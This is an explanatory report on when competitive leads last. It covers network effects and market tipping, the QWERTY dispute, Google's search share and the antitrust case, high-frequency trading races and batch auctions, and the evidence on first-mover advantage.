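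Suppose the keenest buyer would pay $100 above the cost of production for a product that nobody else used, the next keenest $99, and so on. Two firms sell identical but incompatible products, and everyone expects firm 1 to get all the customers. Firm 2 can then charge only $100 above cost, minus $1 for each unit the two firms sell in total, so it can't make a profit once firm 1 sells 100 units. Firm 1 will choose to sell that many if a network of 100 users is worth at least $100 to each user. Two firms can shut out a third in the same way if a network of 50 users is worth at least $50 to each user.

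Even when a monopoly is possible, an equal split between the two firms is also an equilibrium. Either firm could become the monopolist, because their products are the same. Strong network effects therefore don't guarantee that a market will tip, or determine which firm wins if it does. A 1% lead in quality might matter mainly because reviewers notice it and buyers come to expect that product to win.

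### How chance can pick a winner

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models how a market might reach one outcome or the other. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

For example, suppose each customer gets $100 from their favourite technology or $90 from the other, plus $1 for each person who has already adopted the one they choose. In a tie, they take their favourite. At first everyone chooses their favourite, and A's lead goes up or down by one with each customer, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. But once A is 11 adopters ahead, it is worth $1 more than B even to people who prefer B, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same happens if B gets 11 ahead. On average, it takes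 121 customers for one of them to get that far ahead.

A's chance of winning is its distance from B's threshold divided by the distance between the two thresholds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies this standard result to this case.

| A's advantage at the start | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Worth $2 more to everyone | 59% |
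| Worth $5 more to everyone | 73% |
| Five adopters ahead | 73% |
| Worth $11 more to everyone | 100% |

A technology that is 2% better for everyone still loses the market 41% of the time. In the terms used earlier for contests, that is a decisiveness of about 19, and the winner gets every later customer. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the argument, adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

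Nobody owns the technologies in this model, so chance plays a larger role than it would in most markets. If B had an owner, that firm could have captured the example market for about $55 by offering the first customer slightly more than $10 off, the second slightly more than $9, and so on. A's owner would presumably offer discounts too. The firm with the better product could usually afford larger discounts, because it would earn more after winning the market.

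### How much better a newcomer must be

Once a market has tipped, a newcomer has to make up for the incumbent's installed base. For a customer deciding alone,

advantage needed = value of the incumbent's network − value of the newcomer's expected network + cost of switching

Suppose a product is worth $100 by itself and each of its 1,000 users adds 5 cents to its value. The table shows how much more than $100 a newcomer's product must be worth to compete at the same price.

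| Situation | Advantage needed |
|---|---|
| Newcomer has no users | $50 |
| Newcomer has no users, and switching costs $20 | $70 |
| Buyers expect the newcomer to attract 400 new users | $30 |
| Newcomer's users can also reach half of the incumbent's | $25 |
| Users beyond the first 300 add no value | $15 |
| Everyone expects everyone else to switch | −$50 |

In the first row, the newcomer's product must be 50% better to win. In the last row, it could be worth $50 less than the incumbent's and still win, because the network moves with the customers. An installed base therefore gives much less protection when a few large customers can agree to move together.

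### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the most famous supposed case of a market stuck with the wrong technology. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arrived at the QWERTY layout in 1873 after an alphabetical one made his machine jam. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned on them and teachers taught the layout. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the industry had settled too early on an inferior standard. Arthur repeated a report that the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932, was 35% faster.

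Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak only 2.3% to 6.2% ahead. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call the belief that QWERTY is inefficient a misconception.

The size of the speed advantage matters because typists have to retrain. Someone who types for two hours a day would save about six minutes a day with a keyboard that is 5% faster. If retraining took 100 hours, they would need more than four working years to save that much time. With a keyboard that is 35% faster, they would need less than one year.

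Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates the modest claim that the past influences the future from the stronger claim that it locks markets into choices that no longer make sense. QWERTY supports the modest claim. A keyboard that was 5% faster at the same price would normally take sales from its rival, but Dvorak hardly took any. The stronger claim requires evidence that everyone would have gained by switching together, even after paying for the retraining, and the typing studies don't provide it. Network effects also aren't the obvious explanation for QWERTY's dominance today, since people can switch almost any computer to Dvorak in its settings and few do.

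### What keeps a market from tipping

Whether a market will tip depends on how strongly a gain in share leads to further gains. Suppose a product gains one percentage point of share from a sales promotion, and the extra users make it attractive enough to gain another g points. If g is 0.5, the first point brings another half point, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two points. For any g below 1, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − g) points. If g is 1 or more, each round of gains is at least as large as the last, and the market tips.

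We can estimate g by multiplying two quantities: how much an extra point of market share improves the product, and how much share that improvement attracts. Both can change as a market grows, so an estimate from one year may not hold in another.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing products at once, weakens the first link. When restaurants list on two delivery apps, the app with more customers doesn't end up with more restaurants. Interoperability also weakens the link. In Katz and Shapiro's model, complete compatibility leaves only one equilibrium, in which identical firms split the market equally, so firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility. They can veto a joint standard but may be unable to stop a rival from building an adapter, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. In their survey of this literature, Farrell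 and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

Varied tastes weaken the second link. Arthur notes that two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market into the 1920s because the ring needed a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule could use many. In the numerical example above, if customers valued their favourite technology at $50 more than the other, one technology would need a lead of 51 adopters to lock in the market, which would take 2,601 customers on average. The market would never tip if the benefits of adoption levelled off before reaching $50.

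Congestion can even make g negative. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads, because the best dam sites are used first. When returns diminish like this, Arthur's two technologies end up with equal shares.

Low switching costs are a less reliable protection against tipping, because they help a newcomer win customers but also let customers leave a smaller network for a larger one. High switching costs also have mixed effects. According to Farrell and Klemperer, they can encourage small-scale entry but discourage firms from competing for each other's existing customers.

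### Does more data make a search engine much better?

Google has about 90% of the world's web searches, which looks like the result of tipping, but it started behind its rivals. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) credits its early success against AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos to a clean interface and excellent results, although Vaheesan's institute has filed briefs against Google in court.

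People who use a search engine don't benefit directly from one another, so any network effect among them has to come mainly from data. If people who type a certain query keep skipping the first link and clicking the third, the search engine can move the third up. For common queries, it soon has enough clicks to rank the links well. But in a year of Bing's records, almost 39% of searches were for queries that people had made fewer than 100 times, and more data could still improve the results for those.

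*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain with 43,991 queries that were new to Bing. The researchers followed each query for a year and recorded how often people clicked the top result. News stories go stale, which changes how people click even if the results stay the same. To avoid counting that as a change in quality, the researchers used only differences in click rates linked to a change in the top result.

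Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. By the study's formula, the first thousand searches for a query add 4.7 points and the next thousand add 0.6. Earlier studies found gains of similar size. He et al. (2017) found an increase of about 2 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, where the formula gives 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found an increase of 3 to 5 points between one search and 5,000, where the formula gives 6.1.

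The formula predicts that Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. The prediction extrapolates from new queries to popular ones and leaves out other uses of data, such as designing new features.

### Why people use Google and not Bing

Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment with American desktop users in 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for about two months, and 1,461 kept it to the end. About 96% used Google at the start. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into groups, with these results.

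| Treatment of Google users | Bing's share of their searches near the end |
|---|---|
| Control group | 1% |
| Choose a default search engine | 2.5% |
| Offer of payment to use Bing for two weeks, then choose | 22% |
| Offer of $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then no reminder | 40% |

Having to choose made almost no difference, so the effort of changing a setting can't be what kept most people on Google. Two weeks of using Bing made a large difference, and 66% of those who chose to stay with it after the payments ended said it was better than they had expected. The group whose default was changed used Bing even more, partly through inattention. When asked why they still used it, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it.

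Many Google users had only a weak preference for it. During the two weeks, Bing's share of searches was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Even in the $25 group, where the payment was fairly large, about a quarter of searches stayed on Google.

For some of the people who tried Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on every page. Clicks on the top link fell by 15 percentage points, and people rated Bing lower. But Bing's share afterwards fell by only 3.4 points, though this estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points. So even if data made Bing's results noticeably better, Bing might not win many customers.

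The researchers used the experiment to build a model of the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome users choose a search engine at installation | 87.6% |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 79.7% |
| The same, with no inattention or switching costs | 75.8% |
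| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% |

On these estimates, about 76 points of Google's 89-point share reflect what users would prefer if they knew both products and paid attention. The other 13 points come from defaults, inattention and unfamiliarity, which together increase Google's lead over Bing from about 3 to 1 to 8 to 1. Defaults could shift far more than 13 points, but making Bing the default everywhere would leave many people with a search engine they like less, at an estimated cost of $73 per user per year.

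Feedback from data adds only about 1% to the effect of the other changes, so g is about 0.01, far below the level at which a market tips. This estimate is for a mature market, and it doesn't measure how much of Google's quality came from two decades of clicks, or from engineering that its large share of advertising paid for. Some of the 76 points may therefore come from Google's size in earlier years. The participants also take online surveys for money, so $10 may persuade them more easily than it would most people.

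### The court case

In August 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google was spending about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and phones. The court found that these contracts kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve, so it gave data a larger role than Allcott and colleagues do. It also cited Google's internal experiments suggesting that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. This is consistent with the weak response to reversed results in the field experiment.

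The court's remedies, issued in September 2025, require Google to share some search data with competitors and forbid exclusive default contracts. Google keeps its Chrome browser and may still pay to be the default search engine, and those payments keep many people from ever trying an alternative. If the estimates above are right, sharing data will do little for Bing. It could do more for a new search engine that starts with almost no data, because data from the first searches for a query is the most valuable.

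Both sides appealed. Government lawyers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states say that without a ban, Google can use the profits of its illegal conduct to pay for the next round of default placements (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google argues that it competed on the merits, and that doing so is never illegal (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

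## What high-frequency trading shows about competition on speed

People rarely reconsider their choice of search engine, which helps the leader stay ahead. In high-frequency trading, by contrast, computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and firms compete afresh with every price change. A firm that is a few millionths of a second ahead can take the whole profit from a change, but this is typically about £2, so a lead in speed is worth a lot only if it lasts.

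### Why a microsecond can win everything

Futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares trade in Chicago, and funds that hold the same shares trade on exchanges near New York. When the futures price jumps, the funds are worth more too, but offers to sell them stay at the old price until the sellers update those offers.

Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and to sell, is offering 1,000 shares of a fund at $100.01. The futures price jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.05. Whoever buys the 1,000 shares at the old price makes $40. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and nine other firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. The firm whose buy order arrives first makes the $40 and the other eight get nothing, unless the cancellation arrives before all nine orders, in which case nobody makes anything.

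This practice is called *latency arbitrage*. Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it. All ten firms saw the same public price, so the winner needed no extra information. Even if the ten are equally fast, one message has to come first, and the market maker loses nine times out of ten, for an average loss of $36 per jump. If there are 20 ordinary trades of the same size for every jump, it has to charge each of them about $1.80 more to break even.

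Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this on the design of the exchanges, which handle messages one at a time. This creates a true discontinuity, as defined at the start of this report, because the prize stays the same however small the winner's lead.

### Faster trading did not shrink the prize

Budish and colleagues studied the S&P 500 example with price data accurate to the millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The futures and the fund move together almost perfectly over longer intervals, but the correlation disappears over intervals of a millisecond. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a Richmond Fed summary. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react would have been in time for more than half of the opportunities in 2005, but fewer than half in 2011.

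The profit per opportunity stayed constant over those years. It depends on how far the futures price moves before the fund's price follows, and faster trading only changes who gets the money. The researchers estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

Cryptocurrency markets seem to have developed differently. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks a form of arbitrage that takes two steps. It found that on the exchange Binance, the most common delay between the steps for one common type fell from 70 to 80 milliseconds to below 10, and that profit per opportunity fell as well. The reason may be that price gaps widen gradually, so faster traders take them while they are still small. If a price jumped instead, the first trader to arrive would get the full gap, however quickly they arrived.

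### Spending on speed

Spread Networks built a $300 million fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York that cut a message's round-trip time by 3 milliseconds, according to *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021). The cable cost as much as four years of the total profit available from the S&P 500 trade, although traders could use it for other trades too.

Microwave links then beat the cable. Light travels about a third more slowly through glass than through air, so a round trip over 1,200 kilometres takes at least 12 milliseconds by fibre and 8 by microwave. WatersTechnology's *Microwave Gains Ground on Fiber* puts the advantage between Chicago and New Jersey at about 40%, but the signal must pass through 18 to more than 30 relay towers, and the links are less reliable than fibre.

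No signal can travel faster than light, so once several firms have nearly straight microwave routes, they have to look for smaller time savings. They have put their trading programs onto chips and rented space next to exchanges or on the exchanges' roofs. Their leads have shrunk from milliseconds to microseconds (millionths of a second), and sometimes less.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes competition on speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally fast firms share £10 million a year, and either can buy a faster link for £2 million a year. If only one buys it, that firm wins nearly every race and makes almost £8 million after paying for the link. If both buy it, each makes £3 million instead of £5 million. As in an all-pay auction, firms pay whether or not they win.

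### What the losers' messages show

Ordinary market data record completed trades but not failed attempts, so they don't show who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the exchange's replies to firms that tried to buy, sell or cancel too late.

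The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the runner-up's message had reached the exchange first, but tiny random delays in the exchange's systems reversed the order. The races in each stock took a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for 22% of trading by value.

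A tick is the smallest step by which a price can change, and the average race was worth slightly more than half a tick, or about £2. Even a race at the 90th percentile was worth only about £7. The winner lost money in about a fifth of races, at least when measured one second later.

A few firms won most of the races, but they also lost most of them.

| Firm | Share of races won | Share of races in which it was the first loser |
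|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | 18% |
| Second | 18% | 27% |
| Third | 15% | 19% |
| Next three together | 28% | 22% |
| Everyone else | 18% | 15% |

The most successful firm won only slightly more often than it came second, so a single race among the fastest firms is close to a coin toss. The larger gap is between these firms and everyone else. Traders outside the top six supplied 58% of the shares that changed hands in races but took only 20%, so they were often the ones with out-of-date prices. The imbalance can be even greater where slow traders can't adjust in time. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study of dark pools, private venues that often take their prices from public exchanges. The study found that when those prices were out of date, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades.

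Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs other traders £53,400 for every £1 billion they trade. Removing it would reduce the cost of trading by about 17%. This figure ranges from 7% to 42%, depending on how many firms and how short a time between messages the definition of a race requires. If other countries' markets are like London's, races in shares and related funds alone were worth about $4.8 billion worldwide in 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

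It is hard to check whether other markets look the same. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found transactions a few microseconds apart on CME, the Chicago futures exchange. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data leave out the failed attempts that would confirm it.

### Auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in about the last 10 microseconds before an auction closed, a 1-in-10,000 chance. The rest of the time, the market maker could update its price before the auction. If it didn't, the firms that wanted its shares would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards the new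 value.

A *speed bump* is a delay that an exchange deliberately adds to the messages it receives. If it delays every message equally, the fastest firm still comes first. A market maker is better protected if it can change its prices immediately while orders to trade against them have to wait. Another version slows fast connections to match the slowest, but *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) points out that the whole market then runs at the slowest participant's speed. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange may also send better-informed traders to a faster one.

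Exchanges could also sell priority openly. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies a blockchain platform that did this. Traders still pay to go first, but the money goes to the seller instead of into cables and towers.

The best test of batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 of the exchange's largest companies with similar ones in South Korea. After the switch, market makers' losses from prices moving against them rose by 36%, as the theory of latency arbitrage predicts. Their other costs and profits together fell by 11%, partly offsetting this, and investors' trading costs rose by 5% overall. In the least-traded stocks, the two effects cancelled out. Prices did not clearly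 become more accurate.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the same switch. Using Hong Kong for comparison, it reported that the number of shares on offer more than doubled, short-term volatility fell by 18%, and investors saved at least NT$550 million a year. Citadel Securities is a large market maker and profits from continuous trading. Its savings estimate also uses two-minute volatility as a proxy for trading costs. The proxy is weak, because this volatility was about 0.015%, while Indriawan and colleagues measured average trading costs of 0.22% before the switch. The finding about shares on offer is easier to reconcile with that of Indriawan and colleagues, who found a slight fall but counted only the best price level, while Citadel Securities counted the best five.

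Neither study tests the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and colleagues suggested, because Taiwan's were 50 times as long. Long waits seem to harm the market. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) reports that the market improved overall when Taiwan shortened its auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014.

Exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions because they make money from selling fast connections and from higher trading volume. In Taiwan, volume rose after the stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. In 2021 the American exchange operator Cboe got permission to hold periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. Jagannathan (2022) found that one-second auctions would produce nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, and suggested that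 academic research may be missing some reason why such auctions have not been widely adopted.

### Whether fast traders help other investors

Defenders of high-frequency trading point out that investing became much cheaper as computers took over. Aquilina and colleagues agree, but note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s. The benefits of automation don't show that today's race for microseconds is worthwhile.

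Studies of individual changes in speed, summarised by Indriawan and colleagues, give mixed results. Trading costs fell by 2% when an exchange in Sweden let market makers buy faster connections, and by 10% after an upgrade that sped up trading in Japan. But *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) found that trading costs in the United States also fell, by 2.6%, when bad weather disrupted microwave links and some firms temporarily lost their speed advantage.

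These results are compatible if the effect of extra speed depends on which firms get it. A faster market maker can correct its prices sooner and safely charge less. If the firms trading against it become faster instead, it has to charge more.

### One large prize or many small ones

A lead in trading speed wins each race outright, but winning one race doesn't make a firm any faster in the next. For a series of small, separate contests, the value of a lead is roughly

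value = total prizes per day × extra share won × days the lead lasts

The London races in FTSE 100 stocks were worth about £106,000 a day in total. Suppose an upgrade costs £1 million and raises a firm's share of the winnings from 15% to 21%. The upgrade brings in an extra £6,300 or so a day, so it pays for itself only if the lead lasts about 160 trading days, or more than seven months. If rivals catch up in three months, the firm recovers only about £400,000 on this exchange.

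If the same year's winnings, about £26 million, were a single prize such as a patent, raising the chance of winning it by the same six percentage points would be worth £1.6 million. This would be true even if rivals caught up the day after the award, because a firm needs to be ahead only when the prize is decided.

To apply this test, an analyst needs to know how often the contest restarts and whether earlier wins carry over. Counting transactions can mislead, because a customer's first purchase may determine the next hundred if switching is difficult. The analyst also can't assume that a firm would keep its current share without spending, because if rivals are about to upgrade, it may have to spend £1 million just to stay at 15%.

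AI developers compete for both kinds of prize. Some customers use software that sends each request to whichever model is currently best for the price, so a developer that leads for two months gets two months of extra business from them. But a customer that signs a five-year exclusive contract during those two months could keep paying the developer long after its rivals have caught up.

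## How to judge whether a first mover's lead will last

A five-year contract is one of several ways to keep earning from a lead after rivals have caught up. Researchers have mostly studied the others by looking at *first movers*, or pioneers, the first firms to sell a product in a new market. Studies have found that many pioneers failed and that a head start lasts only under certain conditions. These studies came after the 1970s and early 1980s, when business schools and consultants taught that entering first was the way to win.

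### What a pioneer gains and what it gives away

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes three sources of advantage. The first is technological leadership, which comes from having had more practice and sometimes from holding patents. The second is scarce assets, such as the best sites or suppliers, which a pioneer can take before anyone else wants them. The third is the switching costs its customers may face, such as retraining their staff. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects as a fourth source.

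Followers also have advantages. The pioneer pays to develop the technology and to teach customers what the product is for, and followers get much of this for free. They can also wait to see which design customers prefer. A change in technology may give them a new way into the market. The pioneer may be slow to respond, a problem known as *incumbent inertia*, because it has old factories to pay for or fears that a new product will take sales from its existing one.

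In a later review, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery recommend being suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming the mechanism behind it.

### Why early studies made pioneers look so successful

Many early studies used PIMS, a database in which managers answered questions about their own businesses. In this data, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) points out two flaws. PIMS covered only surviving businesses, so pioneers that had gone bankrupt couldn't pull the average down. Managers also decided for themselves whether their business was "one of the pioneers", and 52% said it was, including managers of businesses that competed directly with each other.

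Leaving out failures can make first movers seem to have an advantage when they have none. Golder and Tellis cite a study of Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976. In markets that succeeded, the first newspaper outlived the second, but across all markets the two lasted equally long.

To avoid both flaws, Golder and Tellis looked for records written while each market was young. In the 1960s, for example, *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the industry's most fabulous success, though most people today would guess that the description referred to McDonald's. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books about roughly 500 brands in 50 product categories, and could identify the first seller in 36 of those categories. They also identified the *early leader*, the firm with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

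| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The four pioneers that still led were Crisco shortening, Coca-Cola, RCA colour televisions and Bell telephones. In categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for only five years. Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, compared with 10% for all pioneers, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the gap between that 10% and the 29% in PIMS. Much of the rest probably comes from managers who mistakenly remembered an early leader as the pioneer.

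Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, but this isn't a strong argument for waiting, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. It is fairer to compare pioneers with the average brand. The study covered about ten brands per category, so a brand picked at random would have led its market about 10% of the time, almost as often as the pioneers did. The typical follower may have done worse than that, since small failures leave few records. The results refute the idea that pioneers usually dominate, but they don't show that going first is a handicap.

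Golder and Tellis chose only well-established categories, some of them because they had a famous pioneer, which makes pioneers look more successful. Their definition of failure has the opposite effect, because they counted a brand as failed once it stopped selling under its original name, even if its founders had made a fortune by then.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

In a 1997 review, VanderWerf and Mahon found that 54 of 66 tests supported a first-mover advantage. But tests that used market share were much more likely to show one. When the two researchers excluded tests that used market share or some other questionable methods, the advantage disappeared, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

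First movers can gain a large advantage in market share even when copying is easy. Among the money market funds that Lieberman and Montgomery describe, first movers had an average share of 29%, second movers 19% and third movers 6%. The advantage in profit is less certain. Boulding and Christen returned to the PIMS data in 2003 and found that pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, because their costs were higher.

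Some of the apparent benefit of going first may come from skill. A study of disk drives found that only pioneers with strong technology gained from entering early. Those firms might have done well whenever they entered.

### The pace of technology and the pace of the market

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed in 2005 that a first mover's chance of keeping its lead depends on how fast the technology and the market are changing.

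| | Market grows slowly | Market grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | Lead is likely to last (vacuum cleaners) | Lead can last if the pioneer expands fast enough (personal stereos) |
| **Technology changes quickly** | Even a short lead is unlikely to pay (digital cameras) | Lead may pay briefly but is unlikely to last (web browsers) |

When technology changes slowly, followers have few chances to offer something better. When the market also grows slowly, the pioneer has time to win each new group of customers. Zawya (2005) gives the example of Hoover, which began selling upright vacuum cleaners in 1908. Fewer than 5% of households had bought one by 1930. In a market that doubles every year, half of the customers at the end of the year are new and not yet tied to any company by switching costs.

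Suarez and Lanzolla didn't define "fast" and "slow" in numbers, so an analyst has to choose thresholds. The technology could count as fast if a clearly better product appears before most customers replace their first one. The market could count as fast if most of the customers it will have in three years haven't bought yet.

In *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002) found that pioneers did worse where later entrants could use much better technology and where customers cared more about quality. They also found that pioneers did better where customers cared more about variety.

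*The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) tested the theory on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2008, which included the move from 2G to 3G. In 1999, pioneers had an average operating margin of 37%, compared with 4% for followers. By 2008 the margins were 39% and 28%, so followers had closed most of the gap even though pioneers' margins had not fallen.

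Some of this would have happened anyway as the newer firms grew. Being first added 4.4 percentage points to an operator's margin before 3G and 1.6 points afterwards, holding the previous period's margin and other factors constant. These effects accumulate, so the model's coefficients imply long-run gaps of about 16 and 6 points. The advantage in market share shrank less, from 1.4 points to between 0.9 and 1.3, depending on whether the calculation includes a gain that followers shared. UCLA Anderson Review overstates the result by reporting that both advantages disappeared.

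Fast market growth reduced pioneers' advantage in market share, as the theory predicts, but had no clear effect on their advantage in profit.

### Browsers, search engines and memory chips

Netscape launched its web browser when the technology and the number of internet users were changing very quickly. The table predicts a profitable but brief lead, and that is what happened. Shareholders made enormous gains before the share price collapsed in 1997, after Microsoft's rival browser succeeded. The pace of change is only part of the explanation, because Microsoft also gave its browser away with Windows and so could reach almost everyone who bought a new computer.

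Search engines were changing just as quickly in the 1990s, and Google overtook the pioneers several years after they started. Google then kept its lead, although the same reasoning implied that another company would soon overtake it. One reason may be that technology often becomes more predictable as a market matures, which Lieberman and Montgomery say makes a late entrant's lead easier to keep. An analyst should therefore repeat the test every few years. This explanation would have been harder to give in 2000, though, and Google's default contracts also helped.

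Samsung did not pioneer memory chips, but once it led the market, it kept its lead even though the technology improved rapidly. It entered each new generation of chips before its rivals, so it could charge high prices until they caught up, and it spent the profits on developing the next generation. Each generation needed much the same skills as the last, so rapid progress favoured the firm that already had them. The table doesn't distinguish this kind of progress from a change that makes the leader's skills obsolete.

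### Estimating what a head start is worth

The first step is to identify what the lead rests on. If it rests on know-how, its length depends on how soon rivals acquire that knowledge. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1985 that detailed information about new products typically reached rivals within a year. If the lead rests on a scarce asset, an analyst should check for substitutes and find out when any exclusive contract ends. If it rests on switching costs, its length depends on how many of the market's future customers are already tied to the pioneer. A firm with none of these advantages can expect its lead to last only until someone copies the product.

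The second step is to estimate how much copying would cost and how long it would take. Mansfield found that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they copied 60% of these innovations within four years. A study of 46 major innovations found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. These delays probably overstate how long copying takes, because rivals may wait to see whether a product sells.

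The third step is to ask when the next product generation will arrive and whether customers, skills and assets will carry over to it. If they won't, the contest starts again. The amount by which the pioneer's profit exceeds the follower's over one generation is then roughly

(profit per year while alone × years until copied) + (extra profit per year after that × years left in the generation) − extra development cost

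Suppose a pioneer spends $100 million on a product and a follower copies it for $65 million. The pioneer makes $30 million a year while it is the only seller. After that, switching costs let it earn $5 million a year more than the follower.

| Time to copy | Length of the generation | Pioneer's extra profit | Without switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 years | −$7.5 million | −$20 million |
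| 1 year | 3 years | $5 million | −$5 million |
| 1 year | 6 years | $20 million | −$5 million |
| 2 years | 3 years | $30 million | $25 million |

A longer generation benefits the pioneer only if there are switching costs, because otherwise its advantage ends as soon as the follower arrives. Switching costs let the pioneer keep benefiting until the next generation.

The table assumes that the product sells. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that nobody wants it. If that happens, the pioneer loses its $100 million and the follower spends nothing. With that risk included, the pioneer's expected profit is $2.5 million lower than the follower's, even in the last row.

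Being first into the next generation of a technology can also be a mistake if it depends on other firms' products that aren't ready. Makers of chip-printing machines gained nothing from moving early when the masks and light-sensitive chemicals their machines needed still had technical problems.

### Choosing cases and markets by who won

People often illustrate first-mover advantage with firms they remember because those firms won. Zawya calls Gillette a first mover in safety razors and uses Sony's Walkman to show that a pioneer can keep its lead in a fast-growing market with stable technology. But according to Golder and Tellis, Star sold safety razors 27 years before Gillette, and Panasonic sold personal stereos nine years before Sony. If they are right, the Walkman is evidence against Zawya's claim, because the actual pioneer, Panasonic, lost its lead under the conditions that should have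 helped keep it.

Lists of successful followers, such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook, have the same problem. Each market has one pioneer and many followers, so a follower will usually end up leading the market even if the pioneer has better odds than any one of them. An analyst can avoid this error by listing every firm that entered the market within a set period before looking up what happened to them.

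Researchers can also make almost any winner a pioneer by defining the market narrowly. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower in copying machines, because 3M entered in 1950 and Xerox in 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copiers, which they consider a separate market. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the number of pioneers that still led from four to five (from 11% to 14%), which hardly changes the overall result. But if researchers made the same adjustment for every winner, no evidence could count against first-mover advantage.

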